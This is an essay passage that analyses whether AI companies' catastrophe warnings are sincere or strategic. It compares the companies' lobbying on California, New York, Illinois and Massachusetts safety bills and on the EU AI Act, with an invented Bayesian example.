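Altman called for government licensing in 2023, and two years later he said that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He may have been insincere one of those times, or he may have changed his mind for good reasons. He may also have believed what he said both times, while his company's interests influenced which arguments came to mind.

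AI executives may not want to believe in the danger, since the belief is awkward for someone building the technology. They have more reason to want to believe that their own company will handle the danger better than its rivals would, and that a bill that would slow the company down is badly drafted. Motivated reasoning is therefore more likely to distort their views on regulation than to produce their fear.

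This limits what private documents can prove. An email in which an executive called the danger a useful story would be strong evidence of deceit. One in which he repeated his public fears would be evidence of sincerity, but a person who has deceived himself writes the same thing in private as in public. Questioning an executive who has already made up his mind may not help much either, because it may improve his arguments more than his judgment. In experiments that Kunda describes, people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

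### What each account predicts

In the table's mixed account, the executive really fears catastrophe, but commercial interest affects which remedies he supports, whether or not he notices.

| Evidence | Purely strategic | Purely sincere | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Doubts about the danger, or talk of warnings as a tactic | The same fears as in public | The same fears, with confident reasons for the company to keep building |
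| Timing | Warnings start when there is a product to sell or a bill to influence | Warnings start before the company has a product, and grow with evidence of danger | Early fears, but proposals that change with the company's position |
| Lobbying on catastrophic-risk bills | Opposition if deflecting, support for rules that burden rivals if seeking capture | Support for effective bills, even expensive ones | Support for cheap bills and objections to expensive ones |
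| Lobbying on present-harm bills | Opposition if deflecting, support where rivals would pay more if seeking capture | No clear pattern | Opposition where the rules would be expensive |
| Differences between firms | Firms with similar interests take similar positions | Positions follow the leaders' beliefs, even where interests are alike | Beliefs explain the warnings, and interests explain much of the lobbying |
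| Acts that cost money | Only those that publicity or lighter regulation repays | Large ones, including some that nobody outside would notice | Some, but few that would cost the company its place in the race |

The mixed account fits so many outcomes that it could become impossible to refute. But it does make one testable prediction, that a company's support for safety laws will fall as their cost to the company rises. If a company backed an expensive law and opposed a cheap one that did as much for safety, that would be evidence against the mixed account.

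A sincere executive may also oppose a safety bill because he thinks it would do nothing about the danger or would give less careful competitors the lead. Opposition is therefore evidence that his warning is strategic, but not proof, and Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give it.

### An example with invented numbers

Start with the odds that a company's stance is strategic rather than sincere. For each new piece of evidence, multiply them by how likely that evidence is if the stance is strategic, divided by how likely it is if the stance is sincere:

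new odds = old odds × P(evidence | strategic) / P(evidence | sincere)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that a company's warning is strategic start at 1 to 1, or 50%. The company then lobbies against a safety bill, as 80% of strategic companies and 40% of sincere ones would. Lobbying is twice as likely if the warning is strategic, so the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. Later the company pauses training at real expense, as 20% of strategic companies and 50% of sincere ones would. The pause is 0.4 times as likely if the warning is strategic, so the odds fall to 0.8 to 1, or 44%.

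A warning alone is weak evidence of whether an executive is strategic or sincere, because both are likely to give one. A strategic executive warns because it benefits him, and a sincere one because he is afraid. If an executive is equally likely to be either, and 90% of strategic executives and 80% of sincere ones would warn, hearing the warning raises the probability that he is strategic only from 50% to 53%.

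Adding the mixed account changes the picture more. Suppose each of the three accounts starts with a probability of one third.

| Account | Chance of lobbying against the bill | Chance of pausing | Chance of both | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 80% | 20% | 16% | 25% |
| Sincere | 40% | 50% | 20% | 31% |
| Mixed | 70% | 40% | 28% | 44% |

The lobbying and the pause nearly cancelled out when there were only two accounts to compare. Once the mixed account is included, the same evidence favours it, because a company that is afraid but also has a business to protect is the most likely to both lobby and pause.

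The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A critic who began 80% sure that the stance was strategic, and who considered only a purely sincere and a purely strategic explanation, would still be 76% sure after taking the lobbying and the pause into account.

Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that among strategic companies, those that lobby are no more likely to pause than those that don't. This could easily be false, because a strategic company might pause after its lobbying brought it bad publicity. If that raised its chance of pausing from 20% to 50%, a sincere company would be no more likely to pause than a strategic one, and the probability in the two-account example would stay at 67%. The assumption can also make a single decision look like much more evidence than it is. If a company fought five safety bills and a critic doubled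 the odds that it was strategic each time, he would reach 32 to 1, or 97%. But if one policy director had opposed all five for the same reason, the critic should count them as little more than one piece of evidence.

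## Did the companies support laws aimed at the catastrophes they warn of?

Legislators in four American states have written bills to prevent the disasters that AI executives describe, so the executives' warnings can be compared with how their companies responded to the bills. Anthropic supported most of them, though it weakened the first. OpenAI opposed the first and later accepted laws that require a company to publish its safety rules and hire an auditor to check that it follows them. It now opposes a Massachusetts proposal that would let outsiders judge for themselves how dangerous its models are. Google fought the first bill and the Massachusetts proposal.

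### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

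The bill included versions of safety testing before release and independent audits, two of the three measures that Altman had proposed to the US Senate a year earlier. It did not include the third, a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California because it applied to any company doing business there. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed.

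OpenAI's preference for a federal law was consistent with Altman's earlier request for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to passing such a law in August 2024, so by opposing SB 1047, OpenAI was in practice choosing to have no binding rule on catastrophic risk anywhere in the United States.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta, which gives away the weights of many of its models, objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with them. Its leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so its opposition was consistent with that. Google's opposition is harder to reconcile with the statement, because Hassabis, who ran its laboratory, had signed it, though he did not run the company's lobbying.

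Anthropic told Wiener in July that it would support the bill only if he amended it. It wanted him to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the attorney general from penalising poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should let developers choose their own and hold them liable if those precautions failed. Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor, that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

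Anthropic's reasoning suits ordinary accidents better than the disasters Amodei warns about. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from causing human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, and a company that killed a million people could not pay the damages. The attorney general kept the power to seek a court order against an imminent danger, but Anthropic had still removed one of the few parts of the bill that would have worked before a catastrophe.

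Musk called the bill "a tough call" but wrote that California should probably pass it, even though his company xAI would have had to comply. He was suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and that dispute may have influenced him, but the bill would have burdened both companies in the same way. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged Newsom to sign it.

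Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports that he thought the bill was too stringent and asked a group of leading AI researchers for an alternative. Their report recommended more transparency and more independent scrutiny of models.

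### Transparency laws in California and New York

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required transparency but not much scrutiny. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish the results of their assessments, report major incidents privately to the government, and protect whistleblowers. The risks include attacks with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that a model commits autonomously, and loss of control.

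To meet opponents' objections, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of who must comply. They also raised the revenue above which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. This is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because it spared smaller companies the requirements for large developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also protects developers from some local regulation by overriding any rules that cities and counties adopted from January 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

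Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse SB 53, according to Terms.Law (2026). A month before the bill passed, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already made certain federal or European safety commitments. OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it, but their approval could no longer affect whether it passed, so it is weak evidence that they had wanted the law.

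Policy groups disagree about whether a transparency law is enough. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, considers SB 53 a first step that falls well short of what a national law should require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

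SB 53 has some force because it makes companies legally answerable for their published promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is not a court's finding, but if it is right, OpenAI neglected a duty concerning the same danger that Altman had described to the Senate. The law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because a developer that had never committed to publishing such assessments would not have violated the law by omitting them.

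New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, began as a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after the sponsors accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

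An audit requirement was also removed. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* attributes this to months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", but does not name the companies responsible. Under the final law, a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors, if it uses any. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out that the law does not specify who is qualified to do this work or require anyone to share the results with regulators.

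OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law that Hochul signed, but neither had campaigned for the stronger version. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had taken no position on the bill. He worried that its fines could endanger smaller firms, which was odd because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing.

Bores, whose campaign for Congress was opposed by a super PAC with money from AI investors, has complained that AI companies say one thing in public and lobby for another. The history of his own bill partly supports his complaint, because companies praised it after other people had removed its most demanding parts. But the complaint fits some companies better than others, and it fits trade associations least, since they usually oppose such bills openly.

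### Illinois: audits and a limit on liability

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills in Illinois on what should happen after an AI catastrophe, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected a developer from liability for large-scale harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic lobbied against that bill, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would require developers to keep safety plans that an auditor could check and to take measures to protect children. Neither bill had passed by mid-April (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

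One company backed SB 3444, which would limit its own liability for the kind of disaster its chief executive warns about. An invented example shows how such a limit could weaken the incentive to spend on safety. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, for which the developer would have to pay. The expected cost to the developer is $50 million a year. If spending $20 million on safety would halve the chance, it would reduce that expected cost by $25 million, so even a purely selfish company would do it. Under SB 3444, the spending would save the company nothing, even if it had been careless, as long as it had published its reports and had not been reckless.

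OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it was willing to have the victims of a disaster bear more of the cost. This is much easier to explain if commercial interest shapes which remedies the company favours than if its main concern is preventing the disaster. But it does not show that its executives' fears are fake. A company certain that its models could never cause a catastrophe would have less reason to seek protection from lawsuits about one, though its lawyers might still want protection from lawsuits without merit.

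In May the Illinois legislature passed another bill, SB 315, which is now law. It requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following their own safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. According to NYU Stern, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. They argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. Google and Meta have both belonged to the first two groups, which could object without either company doing so publicly.

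OpenAI's support for SB 315 counts against a simple version of the charge that AI companies warn of future catastrophe to avoid regulation today. The company accepted a binding rule that took effect soon, dealt with catastrophe and went further than any earlier state law. But its support was also strategic. Lehane told WIRED, in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, that OpenAI now wanted a series of states to pass similar laws. Terms.Law reports that he calls this "reverse federalism", with the states converging on one standard while Congress fails to set one. Anthropic has instead tried to get each state to go further than the last. Both companies could therefore support the Illinois bill, OpenAI as a standard for other states to match and Anthropic as a step towards stricter laws.

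### What Massachusetts proposes

Massachusetts was the next state to take up the question. State senator Barry Finegold had earlier filed a bill that would have required developers of the highest-risk models to build in a "killswitch", according to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary. He later sponsored provisions much closer to California's, and the Senate attached them to a $575 million economic development bill. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the package on 24 July.

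The most demanding part is an amendment by Senator Rush (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026). It would require an annual audit of whether a large frontier developer complies with the law's safety requirements, much as in Illinois. It would also require a separate, independent evaluation, at least every 120 days, of how dangerous the company's models are. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described this as a first for an American state. The evaluators would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or to cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

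The developer would first have to write a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models it sells and any substantially more capable ones it uses only internally, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the remaining danger. The developer would hire an outside evaluator within 30 days of each report. To satisfy both time limits, a company would need about four evaluations a year if it reported only every 180 days, but three if it reported every 120 days.

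The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, which might make other dangers grow faster or become harder to monitor. It would also state whether it disagreed with the company's own report. The evaluator itself would release a public version of its findings within 30 days of delivering them.

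Several clauses address the worry that a developer will choose a friendly evaluator. The evaluator could not depend on the developer financially, and would have to tell the attorney general about its funding and any recent work for the developer. The developer could pay it at market rates, but could not make the payment depend on the result. The attorney general could publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on whether they had found real problems in the past. Developers would still choose and pay their own evaluators from among the qualified ones, so evaluators would still be under some pressure to please them.

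The state could not use the findings to halt development. The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the rules, and CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $3 million. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in about 23 minutes. The provision would therefore work mainly through publicity. If an evaluator reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could legally keep selling it, but its customers, insurers, shareholders and anyone who later sued it would know about the finding.

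### OpenAI's and Google's objections

On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to Finegold and to the legislators negotiating the bill, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. OpenAI later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information.

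Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, gave Ryan three arguments. He said reviews every few months would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators fear. He also said that having inconsistent state rules "just means confusion" and would make nobody safer. Finally, he compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, which checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

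The argument about delay is weaker than it sounds. Rush's amendment schedules evaluations on fixed dates, whether or not a model is being released, and doesn't require a company to wait for an evaluator's verdict, so OpenAI could release a defensive model the day before an evaluation began. Evaluations could still cause some delay indirectly, if the same few experts had to answer an evaluator's questions and prepare a release, or if the company hesitated to launch a model shortly before a critical report. In September, Altman called voluntary government review of new models increasingly important, though a review before release is more likely to delay a model than one on a fixed timetable.

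Fowler's argument about inconsistency is better. Preparing different documents for several states takes up safety staff's time without making any model safer. But Massachusetts would mostly add to what California and Illinois require, not contradict it, and a developer could send the same risk report to every state. One thorough evaluation could satisfy several states if they agreed to accept it. Inconsistency is therefore a stronger reason for states to coordinate than for choosing the weaker of two standards.

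His comparison with cars leaves out who decides what the inspector checks. In Illinois the auditor checks whether a company is following its own safety framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass every year, just as a car with bad brakes could pass if its manufacturer had left brakes off the inspector's list. Brian Peters, who heads Anthropic's government affairs in North America, gave the central reply of the provision's supporters when he said that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework", according to Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. He spoke at an event that Anthropic sponsored. Finegold, who also appeared there, would rather leave the matter to Congress, but said that states would keep acting until there was a federal law.

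Google objects that no standards for such tests exist yet, so companies could not be sure what a result meant or whether they had complied. The trade groups made much the same objection in Illinois. It has some merit in Massachusetts, where the attorney general would have up to a year to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications, and the first evaluations could be due before then. The amendment also leaves the testing methods largely to the evaluators. However, companies already test for these dangers and publish the results when they release models. If those tests are good enough for a company to declare its own model safe, it is hard to see why they are too immature for an outsider to repeat.

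In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme to bring outside evaluators into the company. Altman had spoken of giving them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The programme is voluntary, so OpenAI can narrow or end it at any time. The Massachusetts provision would require OpenAI to give evaluators whatever access they reasonably needed, though the company could make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

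### Anthropic's interest in the provision

Anthropic's support for the provision is better evidence of sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53, because the provision would expose its best models to repeated public criticism that it could not edit. However, Anthropic may have already decided to accept part of this burden. In June it had proposed a federal law with regular risk reports and independent evaluators, and a company prepared for that work loses less than a rival starting from nothing. This is a mild version of the accusation of regulatory capture, but the provision applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not protect Anthropic from start-ups.

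Peters also said that the government needs "the power to step in and do something about it" when a company's safety claims turn out to be wrong. The Massachusetts provision gives the state almost no such power, so we can't infer from Anthropic's support for it how the company would respond to a state law that could stop it from releasing a model. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general act against poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and Anthropic asked for that power to be removed.

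Anthropic's employees have also been giving money to Massachusetts politicians. In August they gave nearly $10,000 to Ron Mariano, the Speaker of the House, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee and is one of the six legislators negotiating the final bill (NewBostonPost, *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000*, 2026). By late October they had given more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in the state (Beale, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, 2026). The employees gave their own money, not the company's. The timing and choice of recipients suggest that they wanted to help the provision, which could mean that they feared AI, wanted to help their employer, or both. These gifts are as suspicious as the same gifts from OpenAI's staff would be.

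### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

The House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July without any rules on frontier models, although a House member had proposed adding the same chapter of law in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes how three senators and three representatives have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. Finegold is one of the senators.

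If both chambers do not approve a final text by 5 January 2027, the bill expires and legislators must start again. In mid-November 13 bills were waiting, and Michael Moran, the House majority leader, told Lisinski (*Lower your expectations*, 2026) that he did not expect all of them to pass. By 3 December 12 were left. Michlewitz said that the legislature might not finish them all, while Michael Rodrigues, his Senate counterpart, was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey would also have to agree. She left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, but in September she called for federal regulation of AI (NewBostonPost, *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*, 2026).

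If the provision fails, that would not prove that OpenAI and Google defeated it. The same bill would allow two-family homes on every residential lot, ban cryptocurrency kiosks and let towns bring back happy hour, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). It would also change a tax rebate law that voters approved. A dispute over any of these measures could keep the whole bill from passing. If the negotiators kept Finegold's other AI rules and removed only the evaluations, that would be much better evidence that the lobbying had worked.

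### The companies compared

The table gives each company's position on the main bills. For Meta and Google in Illinois, it gives the position of their trade associations, which may not match what either company wanted.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported |
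| SB 53, California (law, 2025) | Supported | No endorsement, welcomed after signing | No endorsement | No endorsement, welcomed after signing | No endorsement |
| RAISE Act, New York (law, 2025) | Supported the signed version | Supported the signed version | No known position | No known position | No known position |
| SB 3444, Illinois (limit on liability) | Opposed | Supported | No known position | No known position | No known position |
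| SB 315, Illinois (law, 2026) | Supported | Supported | Associations opposed | Associations opposed | No known position |
| Evaluations, Massachusetts (pending) | Supports | Opposes | Opposes | No known position | No known position |

The executives who warned of catastrophe most often do not lead the companies that opposed these laws most often. A critic can cite every row except the RAISE Act's as evidence that "the industry" warns of catastrophe and then fights laws against it, but only by citing different companies for different rows. Meta opposed SB 1047, but its leaders never gave such a warning, so its opposition doesn't show that they warned insincerely. Altman and Amodei did warn of catastrophe, but their companies disagreed about SB 1047, liability and the Massachusetts evaluations. If the warnings were a shared strategy for avoiding regulation, it would be strange for one of the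 main participants to keep asking states for stricter rules on all of them.

OpenAI's record best fits the mixed account. It has accepted duties whose cost it can predict, such as publishing a framework and paying for one audit a year, and resisted those whose cost depends on what an outsider finds or how much damage a disaster causes. Under that account, a company's support should also fall as a law becomes more expensive. Anthropic is the exception, since it now supports the most demanding bill still pending. But all of these laws are cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, so its support for them doesn't show whether it would support an expensive one.

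## What did the companies do about rules on present harms?

AI companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe have often lobbied to narrow rules on present harms, as would be expected if the warnings were meant to deflect regulation. But they have also supported some of these rules, and Meta, whose leaders did not sign the statement on extinction, has resisted European rules harder than OpenAI or Anthropic have. In the lobbying documents that have become public, companies mostly argue that a rule is burdensome, unclear or premature, and they do not argue that legislators should deal with a larger danger first.

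If the warnings were a distraction, we would expect the companies that issue them to fight rules on present harms harder than other companies do, or to use the warnings as an argument against those rules. Opposition alone does not show that the warnings are a distraction, because most industries try to weaken rules on their products.

### How the EU's AI Act works

The broadest law on present harms is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists nine practices that the law bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Companies may sell these only if the systems meet strict requirements, including for traceability and human oversight.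 For limited-risk systems, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The law adds no new duties for most other systems.

The high-risk level is the most relevant to the charge of deflection because it covers discrimination and unfair treatment that people already face. For instance, a rejected job applicant often cannot find out why a program turned her down.

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, classified systems by their purpose. This didn't work well for GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, because the same model could write a poem or assess job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the duties would fall on OpenAI or on an employer who used its model for hiring.

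### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an official who knew about the meeting said the company seemed afraid of overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests. In it OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The draft at the time exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It wanted to exempt any provider that prohibited high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable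 steps against it.

The objection was a good one, because a law should not penalise a company for studying how people abuse its product. But OpenAI's solution would have replaced the Act's requirements with a company's own precautions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the company was in effect saying "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI made three more requests in the white paper. A committee report in the European Parliament proposed to classify systems as high-risk if they produced text that falsely appeared to be written by a human, or realistic fakes of real people. OpenAI wanted to rely on the Act's labelling rules instead. It also asked to be allowed to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time, and for assurance that drafting job descriptions or exam questions would not count as high-risk.

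| OpenAI's request in 2022 | What the law adopted in 2024 says |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Accepted, but general-purpose models have separate duties |
| Rely on labelling for realistic generated content | Accepted |
| Exempt safety updates from new assessments | No such exemption, though changes planned in the first assessment do not need a new one |
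| Leave out the drafting of job descriptions and exam questions | Largely accepted, through a general exemption |

Under the general exemption in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the high-risk list escapes the requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence a decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system.

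OpenAI suggested that the employment category cover only systems that make decisions about workers and candidates or monitor workers' performance, but the adopted list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes targeted job advertisements. In practice, though, the European Commission draws the line close to where OpenAI wanted it. In its examples for education, the Commission exempts a tool that suggests questions for a teacher to use in assessing whether a student is ready for a course. It also leaves out software that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, but it treats a program that ranks candidates as high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it. OpenAI had agreed in 2022 that a system should be high-risk if it made hiring decisions or was the main input to them.

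Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That is mostly true, but Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that build general-purpose systems. The American government made the same argument, telling the EU that requiring every general-purpose provider to manage the risks of such uses would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). OpenAI was then a fairly small company, and legislators might have reached the same result without its white paper.

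The white paper is also weaker evidence for the deflection charge than Perrigo's headline suggests. In it, OpenAI defended its products by describing its existing safeguards and the low stakes of particular uses, much as a company with no views on the distant future would have. It did not mention extinction or loss of control.

### Altman's threat to leave Europe

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency and signed the statement on extinction. That same month, he told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the EU's AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but could "cease operating" in Europe if it was unable to. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave.

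The remark is better evidence for the charge than the white paper, because Altman was resisting a real law while calling for one that did not yet exist. But OpenAI's main worry was still that the Act would treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, and Altman had told the Senate that a licence should not apply to existing models either. He at least consistently wanted light rules for current systems and strict ones for much more capable systems, which an executive could want for either sincere or strategic reasons.

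By late 2023, negotiators were arguing about general-purpose models again. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) accused the companies of lobbying behind closed doors to leave the most advanced AI unregulated. It cited biased algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia that had falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Those algorithms were not advanced general-purpose models, however. The rules in dispute would also have dealt with catastrophic risks, so companies that opposed them were resisting regulation of both present harms and future catastrophes.

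The adopted law puts general-purpose models in their own category, with stricter rules for the most capable, which it describes as having "systemic risk" (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported a separate category. The category carries real duties, since providers must publish summaries of the content they use for training, as OpenAI's *EU AI Act* acknowledges.

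### A test in the EU's code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI could sign to show they were complying with the Act. It has one chapter on transparency, one on copyright and one on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks. A company that warned of catastrophe to distract from present harms would probably sign only the safety chapter.

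Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. It said that the other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all three chapters, and Meta refused to sign any, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it thought went beyond the Act. Among the companies whose leaders had warned of extinction, only xAI acted as we would expect if the warnings were meant to deflect rules on present harms. This is a mild test, because a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

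### Who wanted to delay the Act

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 companies began asking for more time. OpenAI's "EU Economic Blueprint" called for reviewing and simplifying European AI rules, which the company said could hurt the region's competitiveness (PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that in July nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, including the high-risk rules. The Commission at first resisted a general delay, but in November it proposed one for high-risk systems.

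*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is the most detailed study of this lobbying. It compares the Commission's proposed amendments with papers that companies and trade associations had sent to the EU and national governments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and DigitalEurope, two trade associations whose members include the largest technology companies, had each asked for a delay of at least 12 months after technical standards or guidance became available. Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the Act, arguing that Europe could otherwise fall behind in the global AI race.

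The Commission also proposed to abolish the duty to register systems that their providers had judged exempt. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, two associations whose members include large technology companies, had asked for this. Without this registration, outsiders would find it much harder to discover that a company had wrongly exempted a program that screens job applicants. The request was more worrying than OpenAI's in 2022 because it would have weakened a safeguard on the exemption itself.

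Such a comparison can show that officials proposed what companies wanted, but not that they did so because companies wanted it. The two groups oppose the changes, and they looked for requests that matched the proposal without counting those that officials ignored. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* lists Meta, Google and Microsoft as not having responded to the analysis. The analysis's passages on the AI Act quote Meta, Google and trade associations, but no lobbying paper from OpenAI or Anthropic. That absence may be the most useful part of the analysis for judging the deflection charge, though either company could still have lobbied in meetings or through an association.

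The official reason for the delay was that the system for enforcing the rules was not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described late appointments of national authorities and a lack of technical standards, guidance and compliance tools. Companies outside the AI industry also had real difficulty with the rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cited makers of machinery and medical technology that were already struggling with the high-risk classifications, and few of them had ever warned that AI could end humanity. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) welcomed the proposal but asked for more realistic deadlines.

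Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the delay covers systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. The rules for these systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. If a CV-sorting program wrongly rejects an applicant before then, the applicant will have to rely on data protection law and older laws against discrimination.

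Stan (2026) found in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considered the EU's wider programme of deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU had only given itself more time. Her criticism shows that people can object to these rules without having an AI product to sell.

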